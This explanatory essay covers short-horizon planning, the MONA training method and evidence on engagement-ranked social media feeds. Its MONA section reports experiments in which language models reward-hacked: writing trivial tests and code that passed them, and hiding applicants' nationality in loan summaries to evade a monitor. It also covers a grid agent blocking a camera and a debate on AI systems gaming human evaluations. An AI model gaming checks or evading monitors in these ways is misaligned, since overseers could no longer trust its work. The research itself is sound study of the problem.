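The first part, H\* − H, is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and the second, 2cH², is the loss from using an inaccurate model. The number c is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. If we ignore c's slight dependence on H, the limit is lowest at H = 1/(4c). With H\* = 100 and c = 0.0125, for example, the best horizon is 20 steps. Sixteen times as much data cuts c to a quarter and raises the best horizon to 80 steps.

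The limit is too loose to set a horizon in practice. In the 20-step example it allows a loss of 90, when no plan could earn more than 100. The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten situations and two actions, and gave the system between 5 and 50 short sequences of random experience. They judged the results with γ = 0.99. The best planning γ rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps. These problems probably favour short planning, because actions lead to randomly chosen situations, so the effect of any one choice soon fades.

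Limited computing power had a similar effect to limited data. In RockSample, a standard test problem, the system had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of possible futures before each move. An intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

With an exact model and enough computing power, nothing beats planning over the full horizon. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, examine which features of a problem limit the loss from shorter planning in that case. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions.)

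A system can plan further ahead in some situations than in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that sets the planning horizon for each situation according to how much error the model accumulates around it. The method learned more efficiently than the alternatives tested. By the same reasoning, a company that knows little about how its users will behave in a year may serve their long-term interests better by planning for next month, and should look further ahead as its predictions improve.

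### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Jiang and colleagues assume that the reward is right and the model of the world is inaccurate. If the reward is wrong, a long horizon also lets the system learn to use early steps to set up undeserved reward later. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way its designers did not intend and would not accept.

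*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prevent it, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for the reward at its own step, as if the discount factor γ were 0. But that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer, a person or another model, makes this judgement without seeing the action's later results. The system can then learn to take actions that help later, but training encourages only plans whose value the overseer can recognise in advance.

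In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that was rewarded for passing those tests. Another model had already rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on a thorough set of tests that the researchers had kept back.

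The language model could already solve such problems well, so the researchers instructed it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Without that instruction, MONA did not improve its performance, though ordinary training still led to cheating.

In the next experiment, the model summarised each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. In the invented data, an applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. After ordinary training, the model could describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor didn't detect this, and the decisions followed nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and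 swapping nationalities didn't change its results.

A third experiment varied the horizon. An agent in a small grid world earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task as soon as it detected a box going in. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it did the task as intended. When the approval was inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but at some horizons it still did so without cheating.

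The rule that the overseer must not see outcomes conflicts with Liang and colleagues' proposal to show raters real or simulated outcomes before they give feedback. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a fixed copy of the model to simulate the loan decisions. When they based the overseer's approval on these simulated outcomes, the cheating returned. The model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the copy responded to it.

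But MONA would not stop a chatbot from falsely telling a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, because that takes only one step and the rater approves of it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest preventing such failures with better oversight, which they expect to be easier than detecting a multi-step trick.

MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016 AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder at first but later proved brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so MONA would have been unlikely to teach it. In Go, ruling out such moves would only weaken play, because the reward is exact. MONA is worth using only where the reward is unreliable and a plan the overseer can't understand may be a bad one.

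In theory, this loss of performance can be zero. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best strategy if the approval for each action equals the reward an ideal strategy would earn after it. If overseers instead base approval on the reward a particular expert would earn, the trained system does at least as well as that expert. Real overseers can only estimate these rewards.

A moderately longer horizon can do worse than a short one, even with an accurate reward. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, the most possible, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. They proposed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't follow, but did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, for which they preferred closer monitoring.

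### Whether easily measured goals win the competition

Narrow metrics might also spread because they help organisations outcompete others. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that easily measured goals are easier to pursue, so organisations that have them are more successful and come to control more resources. AI systems would add to this advantage, because developers select them by trial and error, which requires a measurable result. People's own reasoning about the future they want would gradually lose influence. If Christiano is right, systems with narrow metrics could keep succeeding by their own measures for decades while society ended up worse off, which would make the own-metric claim false and the welfare claim true.

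Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, disputed this. He argued that easily measured goals have an advantage only where success depends on people who watch the metrics. Where success depends on reality, he said, a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth, and maximising short-term customer retention loses customers in the long term. Christiano replied that money, user numbers and survival are easy to measure too, and that companies benefit because their short-term measures lead to these longer-term goals.

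Ngo and Christiano were partly discussing different things. Ngo's examples are short-term goals, whereas Christiano's claim is about goals that are easy to measure, which can extend over many years. To refute Christiano, Ngo would need cases where organisations pursuing measurable long-term goals lose to organisations whose goals are hard to measure. His best candidate is innovation, which he considers the main driver of the economy and very hard to measure.

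Ngo also doubted that competition is strong enough to force harmful choices. The biggest technology companies have large cash reserves, and governments already regulate finance and health care to prevent much smaller risks. Christiano answered that he wasn't predicting stronger competition, only a growing gap between how easily organisations can pursue measurable goals and how easily they can pursue other goals.

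They disagreed most about what AI systems learn from training. Ngo argued that a system able to pursue a goal for months against human opposition would need a broad understanding of the world, and so could also understand vague goals. He thought developers would probably train it on short tasks with quick feedback, and that on longer tasks it would apply a general habit of following instructions, which doesn't favour measurable goals over vague ones.

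Christiano thought the system could just as easily learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly, which would earn more reward in training wherever it differs from following the instructions. Ngo responded that a system can't fool people well for most of its training, so it could learn to follow instructions first. Christiano regarded the question as open, and put the chance of a good result, if people really try, between 25% and 75%.

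Ngo's other defence was that people can check systems after training. Feedback for training has to take little time and effort to produce, but people can put far more into evaluating a system in use, and can follow its effects for years. A system that never trained on those evaluations could not have learned to game them. Christiano expected developers to train systems to do well on the later evaluations too, and thought it realistic to collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans for this purpose. Ngo replied that selecting systems by results that take a year to arrive is too slow to shape them much.

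Neither offered experimental evidence, though the progress of agents trained on automatically checked rewards now provides some. The later evaluations protect people only if they measure something closer to the target than the training feedback does. Christiano doubted that they would, because he expected both the evaluations and the feedback to measure how good the results look to people.

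## Feeds and adverts: effects on long-term use

Social media companies have run experiments lasting months or years that test the own-metric claim, which is that a system tuned to a narrow metric will eventually fall behind on that metric. The companies measure use by impressions, time spent and retention. Engagement ranking keeps its lead over a roughly chronological feed for as long as anyone has measured, but its lead is much less secure against the same kind of ranking with something added.

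### Engagement ranking against chronological feeds

Cunningham and colleagues describe three public results. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and after 10 days they were spending 3% less time on the site. In similar experiments in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. A 2022 paper reported that users in a chronological group Twitter set up in 2016 had about 38% fewer impressions a day than other users.

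Facebook's 2018 gap was still growing when the experiment ended, and Twitter's remained large in a group that had existed for years. If people gradually tired of engagement-ranked feeds, we would expect these gaps to shrink and eventually reverse.

All three figures measure how much people used the sites, and a person can spend 20% less time on Facebook while opening it just as often. Companies at the workshop behind the paper said that retention was substantially lower too, but Cunningham and colleagues give no figures for it. The experiments also don't show how people's posts might change if a whole platform switched to a chronological feed. They usually didn't compare pure versions of the two feeds either, since both contained some quality filters.

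A chronological feed uses almost none of what a company knows about its users' interests. Its poor results show that predicted engagement contains a lot of information about what keeps people using a site, which is an argument for using a precise proxy. The results don't rule out a measure that works better than engagement.

### When the early winner fell behind

In its experiment with quality terms, Facebook compared two engagement-ranked feeds. The one with fewer quality terms produced slightly more impressions after a month but less activity overall after two years. Cunningham and colleagues take the early result from an internal Facebook document and the later one from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They don't say how much lower activity was after two years, so removing quality terms could have reduced it by a lot or very little.

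YouTube saw a similar reversal, and sooner. It lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", and three weeks later watch time was down 0.5%. By three months, watch time had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. A company that cared only about long-term watch time would have benefited from the change, but a launch test of one or two weeks would probably have counted against it.

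YouTube's often-cited 2012 decision to optimise for watch time as well as clicks is weaker evidence for broad objectives, because watch time is itself a form of engagement and YouTube only moved from one narrow metric to a combination of two. Clicks fell at first and retention rose in the long term, which shows that one engagement metric can be a much better guide to retention than another. The case would support the own-metric claim only if clicks had later risen above their old level, and Cunningham and colleagues report no such recovery.

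Workshop participants found that actions which take more time, effort or intent tend to predict retention better. For example, writing a long comment tends to be more predictive than writing a short one, as does bookmarking a post compared with just seeing it.

Notifications are a simpler case, because a company can raise visits today by sending more of them. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes an account by Facebook data scientists, describes a year-long test of sending people only a few notifications. Visits dropped at first, then slowly recovered, and by the end of the year people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more than others. The data scientists attribute this to less disruption, which they say led people to open the app more often of their own accord. The quoted passages don't include the size of the difference. The data scientists also recommend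 sending the most relevant notifications, such as those that a model expects users to rate five out of five in a survey, so the benefit could come from better selection as well as lower volume.

Instagram reduced its notifications without broadening its objective. It had been choosing them with a model that predicted whether the user would click. But some people who click on a notification would have opened the app anyway, so a click doesn't show that the notification made a difference. Meta (2022) describes a replacement that estimates this difference and targets the users and notifications for which it is largest. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement.

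*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* explains that worse search results make people search more at first, because they have to try again. If its results got worse, a search engine judged on the number of searches would look better until people started to abandon it.

These examples probably overstate how often a broader objective works better, since companies have more reason to publicise a change that helped users and the business than one that hurt both. We also can't infer much from the fact that most platforms put substantial weight on quality. Workshop participants generally believed that many quality measures raise retention, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that platforms also use them to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores.

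*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested changes intended to make social media less divisive, partly by showing people "bridging" content, which appeals across political lines. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A company that aimed to make its feed less divisive might therefore lose or gain a little use, depending on the platform.

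### How Google separated immediate effects from learned ones

A reversal over several months doesn't prove that users changed their behaviour. Facebook may have improved its quality terms during the two years, for example. The ordinary feed could then have pulled ahead even if nobody had learned to avoid clickbait.

Google's search-advertising team found a way to tell these explanations apart. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe it in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, a summary of their paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015). They wanted to measure "ads blindness", in which users become less inclined to click on adverts, and its opposite, "ads sightedness".

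Suppose Google wants to know what happens if it shows three adverts with each search instead of two. It randomly divides browsers, which it recognises by their cookies, into two groups and keeps the groups fixed for months. The table shows invented numbers of advert clicks per 100 searches for each group over the course of the experiment.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | What a gap between the groups reflects |
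|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 2 adverts, 10.0 clicks | 2 adverts, 10.0 clicks | A fault in the experiment |
| First day of the test | 2 adverts, 10.0 clicks | 3 adverts, 13.0 clicks | The extra advert |
| Last day, three months later | 2 adverts, 11.0 clicks | 3 adverts, 14.2 clicks | The extra advert, the season and learned behaviour |
| After the test | 2 adverts, 10.0 clicks | 2 adverts, 9.2 clicks | Learned behaviour |

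During the test, Group B's users become 8% less willing to click, but the group's lead only falls from 30% on the first day to 29% on the last. The test ends in the holiday season, when people are shopping and the third advert adds 40% to clicks instead of 30%, which hides the fall. It becomes visible only when both groups see the same adverts again, because the only remaining difference between them is what they saw before.

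Hohnhold and colleagues tried to correct for seasons and software updates with statistical models instead, and found it practically impossible. Learned effects are often much smaller than immediate ones, so a slight change in the immediate effect can hide them, and too many things can cause such a change. Executives would also have had little reason to trust a result that depended mainly on the model's assumptions.

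This design gives no answer until the test is over, so the team added another set of browsers, which it chose afresh every day from a large pool. Each one showed three adverts on the day it was chosen and two on almost all other days. On any day of the test, these browsers and those in Group B showed the same number of adverts, but Group B had been showing three for weeks. The difference in clicks between the two sets measured what Group B's users had learned so far.

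The team used this comparison to follow the effects of 10 changes to the number of adverts and the way Google ranked them. In each case users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. An exponential curve described the process reasonably well:

L(t) = L(1 − e^(−rt))

Here L(t) is the learned effect after t days, L is its eventual size, and r is the speed of learning, which was roughly the same for all 10 changes. As a hypothetical example, if half of the effect appeared in 30 days, a two-week test would capture 28% of it and a three-month test about 88%.

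People became less willing to click on adverts after seeing or clicking on ones that were irrelevant or led to poor pages, and more willing after good ones. Google could therefore predict these learned effects from the quality of adverts, which it could measure in a short test. It had very little data to base the predictions on, because each observation was a study that usually took about three months. The predictions worked for a fairly wide range of changes to which adverts appeared, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

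People who delete their cookies drop out of such a study, so the results might apply only to those who keep them. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their findings, because there is no obvious reason why a bias in cookies should vary with the quality of adverts. Stronger treatments also had larger effects. A more serious limitation is that experiments on users can't show how advertisers respond.

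In 2011 Google used the results to change the formula that decides which adverts appear and in what order, so that it accounted for the long-term effect of showing each one. The new formula gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking on an advert. After finding strong learned effects on smartphones, Google also cut the number of adverts there by about half over two years.

Hohnhold and colleagues say the smartphone cut was good for both users and the business, but their summary gives no revenue figures. In the paper's abstract, they are cautious about the wider internet, where they expect the long-term effect of fewer adverts on business to be "neutral, or even positive". A later, similarly titled blog post, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), presents the study as proof that Google earns more by showing fewer adverts, and concludes that most websites show too many to maximise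 their long-term profits. That conclusion depends on how strongly each site's users react to adverts, which a study of Google's search page can't establish.

Separating immediate from learned effects also makes it clearer when the own-metric claim should hold. If a change raises a metric by a proportion g at once and users then learn to respond less by a proportion l, the metric ends at (1 + g)(1 − l) times its original level. With the 8% learned loss in the table, the metric ends above its original level only if the immediate gain exceeds about 8.7%. Three adverts would still produce about 20% more clicks than two, because the immediate gain was 30%. If that gain had been 5%, Google would have ended up with fewer clicks.

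The same arithmetic may explain why some leads on social media reverse and others persist. Removing Facebook's quality terms raised impressions by about 0.4%, so a learned loss of about 0.4% would cancel the gain. But if people spend 20% less time on a chronological feed, users of the engagement-ranked feed would have to cut their time by 20% to erase the difference. Ranking by engagement can keep use well above that of an unranked feed for years and still leave it slightly below that of a feed whose formula penalises clickbait.

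Google still designs some experiments to let users learn. Its *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes a test that removed news results for 1% of users in eight European countries. Users stayed in the same group from the first day to day 78. This gave learned behaviour time to develop, but the result during the test combines the effect of learning with the immediate effect of losing the news.

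### Predicting retention from early signals

Training a ranking system directly on retention is hard. Xu, Chung and colleagues at Google (2022) explain in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* that there are few retention outcomes to observe and each is only weakly connected to any single recommendation.

Companies also struggle to find the weights on clicks, replies and other actions that would maximise retention. According to Cunningham and colleagues, testing all the combinations would require too many large, long experiments. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but differences between users introduce bias that is hard to remove.

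The usual solution is to find something that happens soon after a recommendation and predicts whether the user will return, train a model to predict that early event, and add its prediction to the ranking formula. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* applied a related method to podcasts, optimising for outcomes over several weeks or months, and reported substantial gains over other approaches.

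Pinterest, a site where people collect images and links, has published one of the more detailed recent examples. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) began with people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. They looked for behaviour on a given day that predicted a lasting increase, defined as at least three active days in each of the following two weeks. About 4% of these users did so.

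The researchers started with 174 measures of behaviour and combined them to produce about a thousand. They divided the number of actions by the number of Pins the user saw, then subtracted the user's typical rate over the previous two weeks. Without this adjustment, someone who scrolls past 300 Pins can appear more interested than someone who studies 30, because they had more chances to click.

After the adjustment, clicking on Pins and browsing lightly across many categories predicted less activity later, where before they had seemed to predict more. Saving Pins, following one related Pin to another, and exploring several categories in depth still predicted more activity. Given one user who became more active and one who did not, the final model correctly identified which was which 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

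The link between these signals and retention may not be causal. Someone planning a wedding will save many Pins and come back often, whatever the feed recommends. Wang and colleagues propose that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead to a quicker return, but they acknowledge that their evidence for this is observational. They therefore turned the signals into rewards and tested them in randomised experiments on the home feed.

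One reward adds up the valuable actions that follow a recommendation, such as downloads and screenshots, and gives less weight to later ones. Another penalises Pins that people open and leave almost at once. Pinterest added predictions of both rewards to the usual weighted sum and chose the weights so that retention improved while immediate engagement stayed level. To encourage new interests, it doubled the weight of training examples in which a user acted on a Pin unlike anything in their history.

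| What Pinterest encouraged or penalised | Change in successful sessions | Change in total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads and screenshots later in the session | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Opening a Pin and leaving it almost at once (penalty) | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Acting on a Pin outside the user's past interests | +0.1% | +0.15% |

A session is "successful" if it includes at least one action such as a search, a save or a download, so the number of successful sessions is mainly a count of active visits. Rewarding downloads and screenshots also increased the number of people active each week by 0.1%, and a similar change to notifications increased it by about 0.11%.

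Pinterest's first penalty for quick exits counted any visit to a Pin of less than a second, with no valuable action afterwards, as a bad sign. Overall home feed results improved, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement gradually falling among less active users. The change had also drawn activity away from other parts of the site. Very short visits were more often useful for less active users than for others, so Pinterest lowered their threshold to half a second. In a month-long test of the new version, trends in active users were positive for both groups.

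This improves on ranking by the next click, but the horizon is shorter than the paper's title suggests. The system Wang and colleagues describe matches each recommendation with what the user does later that day, and the home-feed experiments ran for three to four weeks. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos still looked like a loss at three weeks, so a month may be too short to show where users' behaviour will settle.

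Another Pinterest project uses a signal that takes longer to appear. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2026) link each saved Pin to later visits in which the user looks at it again, then rank Pins partly by how likely they are to bring people back. This raised the number of active users by 0.1% on a service with more than 500 million users. The paper's 2025 version reports an experiment on 24 million people and mentions that Pinterest's earlier attempts to make recommendations more diverse had reduced clicks and saves by more than 1%. Broadening a feed can therefore reduce engagement at first, and the later benefit has to be large enough to make up for that.

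Platforms can also ask users questions instead of watching what they do. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), researchers at Meta, developed a survey measure called *Retentive Relevance*, which asks people whether they intend to return to the platform for similar content. The answers were better than clicks, likes or other survey questions at predicting whether people came back the next day, particularly for people with little history on the platform. The team trained a model to predict everyone's answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings, and used the predictions to adjust scores in the last stage of ranking. In a 14-day experiment, engagement, retention and content quality all improved.

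In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using such surveys in ranking helps retention, although several platforms had told them that answers to at least one of their surveys correlated with retention. The experiment by Bakhshi and colleagues now provides some evidence, but only on next-day return and two weeks of use, which the paper calls "short-horizon" outcomes. It can't rule out a later reversal in either direction.

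Predicting the answers is difficult. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Such predictions can still help when a company averages over billions of recommendations, but they are a poor guide to what any one person thinks of any one post.

Meta has used a related survey on Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) says that models trained only on engagement tend to recommend videos that have high short-term value but miss people's true interests, which can include a video's sound and style as well as its topic. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, Meta reported that after it began using the survey, people saw more good niche videos and fewer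 generic popular ones, and likes, shares and follows increased. Likes, shares and follows are the same engagement measures that the survey was meant to improve on.

A longer experiment on Reels used the peak–end rule from psychology, which holds that people remember an experience mainly for its most intense moment and its ending. *Can Psychological Heuristics Enable Long-Term Optimization* describes a system that identifies these moments in each viewing session, uses them to predict whether the viewer will return, and adds the prediction to the ranking formula. In a large, long-term field experiment, the system increased the number of daily users, the number of sessions and use of the wider Facebook app. A feed may therefore do better by learning from a few memorable videos than by giving every video equal credit for the user's return.

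### Longer, but not much broader

Most of these systems track other behaviour besides clicks, and some ask for users' opinions, but they use the extra information mainly to predict whether people will come back. Their objectives cover a longer period than a click does, but the underlying goal is about as narrow. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still working out what a good long-term experience is, and say they will concentrate on one aspect of it, whether users revisit the platform.

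The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes a standard that isn't tied to retention. A platform meets it by prioritising what people want when they think carefully about their future, which it can learn from stated preferences, surveys or actions that take deliberate effort. Pinterest's attention to saves partly fits this standard, because saving a Pin is more deliberate than glancing at it. Bakhshi and colleagues also ask people for a considered judgement, but about whether they will return, and someone can fully expect to return to an app they wish they used less.

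Suppose such a person cuts their use from two hours a day to one visit a week and is glad they did. A feed that helped them do this would have succeeded by the institute's standard. The number of weekly users would stay the same, but daily users, sessions and next-day returns would all fall.

A company that wants only retention still has reason to care about other qualities, but only those that affect whether people return. Google counted satisfaction after a click because it affected later clicks, and Facebook's penalties for clickbait protected later use. Optimising for a longer period can therefore broaden a ranking formula without any change in the company's goal.

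## Feeds: effects on users' satisfaction, well-being and politics

People who use social media often regret the time they spend on it. If they keep scrolling after they have had enough, a feed that learns from their behaviour will offer more of whatever kept them there, even if the company only wants to please them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this by giving each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The model is relevant to the welfare claim that a system tuned to a narrow metric ends up worse for its users or for society, whether or not the metric improves.

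### How more use can mean less benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who always refills it makes the same mistake as a platform that treats every extra minute of use as enjoyment, though refilling would be fine if the bowl held salad.

In the model, a post appeals to the user's impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next post. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how visits usually turn out. The model counts only the reflective self's benefit as the user's welfare.

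The reflective self gains an average value v from each post until it has had enough. After each post there is a probability q that it wants more, so on average it has had enough after 1/(1 − q) posts. From then on it gains nothing, but the user is stuck until a post fails to appeal to the impulsive self. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. These assumptions give two formulas:

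- Average posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Average net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

As an invented example, suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the platform gradually chooses more moreish posts. These posts may be no better for the reflective self, or slightly better, so that v rises to 2 + 0.4p.

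| Moreishness (p) | Posts per visit | Benefit if moreish posts are no better | Benefit if they are slightly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If moreish posts are no better than other posts, use nearly doubles between the first row and the fourth while the benefit falls from 10 to 1. If they are slightly better, use and benefit both rise at first, then benefit falls while use keeps rising. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in both cases use peaks exactly where the user gets no benefit. Just beyond that point the user quits "cold turkey", and the platform gets no warning because use has grown with every previous change.

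If p is 0 and the platform keeps the reflective self interested for longer, use and benefit rise together. Raising q to 0.95 gives 20 posts per visit and a benefit of 20. A platform can't distinguish this by visit length alone from the 19 posts that left the user with a benefit of 1.

Retention doesn't help much in the model, because people keep coming back as long as their visits are worth something to them overall, which is true in every row of the table except the last.

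The model assumes that the reflective self is right about the user's interests and predicts visits accurately, and it leaves out how habits build up. Still, some real behaviour resembles the model. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the site's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

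### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Participants read all the tweets in random order. For each one, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

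Engagement ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 SD. The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to their authors' political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. After reading them, people felt worse about the opposing political side, by 0.17 SD. They also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious than after reading the chronological tweets, but slightly happier too.

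Overall, people wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 SD), but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones (by 0.18 SD). What people engaged with therefore conflicted with what they said they wanted for political tweets, but not for the feed as a whole. Even so, the overall gain in satisfaction was very small for a ranking that greatly increases use.

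Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person, by keeping the ten each person most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement-ranked feed. But most of this improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from their feelings after reading the engagement-ranked tweets.

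Asking people what they want can therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. The researchers avoided this with a small change to the formula, choosing the less hostile tweets when several had the same rating instead of choosing at random. Hostile content then fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side.

Only about twenty tweets were available, half of them selected for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to promote. A platform could choose from far more. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts it has already shown them.

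### Switching an algorithm off and on

Milli and colleagues measured reactions moments after people read each tweet. To measure longer-lasting effects on political attitudes, researchers have to assign people to different feeds and survey them weeks later. In the best-known experiments of this kind, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users roughly chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election.

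These users spent much less time on the sites, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes, including affective polarisation (feeling warmly towards one's own party and coldly towards the other). In other experiments from the same project, removing reshared posts from people's feeds or reducing posts from like-minded sources didn't change polarisation either.

The ordinary feeds ranked posts by engagement but also used measures of quality. Switching people to a chronological feed weakened both, which may partly explain the result. Cunningham and colleagues report that the switch raised the share of untrustworthy content that people saw by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

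Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*: switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had to change feeds and others kept the one they had, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in each direction.

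Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. Across all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 SD. People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change.

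X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional media. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was turned off, so a chronological feed still showed posts from accounts the algorithm had introduced. If something similar happened on Facebook before 2020, three months without the algorithm would reveal little about its earlier influence.

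The comparison that switched the algorithm off had about three times as many participants as the one that switched it on, so a smaller sample does not explain its null result. But the two groups were different kinds of user. The algorithmic feed was the default, and only 24% of participants had been using the chronological one. Those users may respond unusually strongly when paid to switch.

Whether a shift towards conservative views is a harm depends on one's politics. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation or well-being in either direction. They tested X's algorithm as a whole, so they can't tell whether predicting engagement or another part of the algorithm favoured conservative posts.

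### Feeds designed to be less divisive

Researchers can now test alternatives to both kinds of feed without a company's help by using browser extensions that rearrange posts as they load. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). They used a language model to find political posts with at least four of eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. In one experiment the extension moved these posts down participants' feeds, and in a parallel one it added more of them.

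The experiments lasted ten days and changed people's feeds for the last seven. In total, 1,256 people completed them. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The first estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Neither experiment significantly changed engagement.

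*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, published in March 2026, reports a much larger and longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, researchers changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users in the United States. Of the 9,386 participants, a control group kept their ordinary feeds and the rest got one of five alternatives, three of which the researchers chose through a competition.

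| Alternative ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
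| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that suited the user, from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 SD |

Across all five rankings, the index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The index combined the warmth ratings with questions about being friends with people from the other party. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers say this reverses about two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. But the national trend is only about 0.6 degrees a year on a 100-degree scale, so the change is still small.

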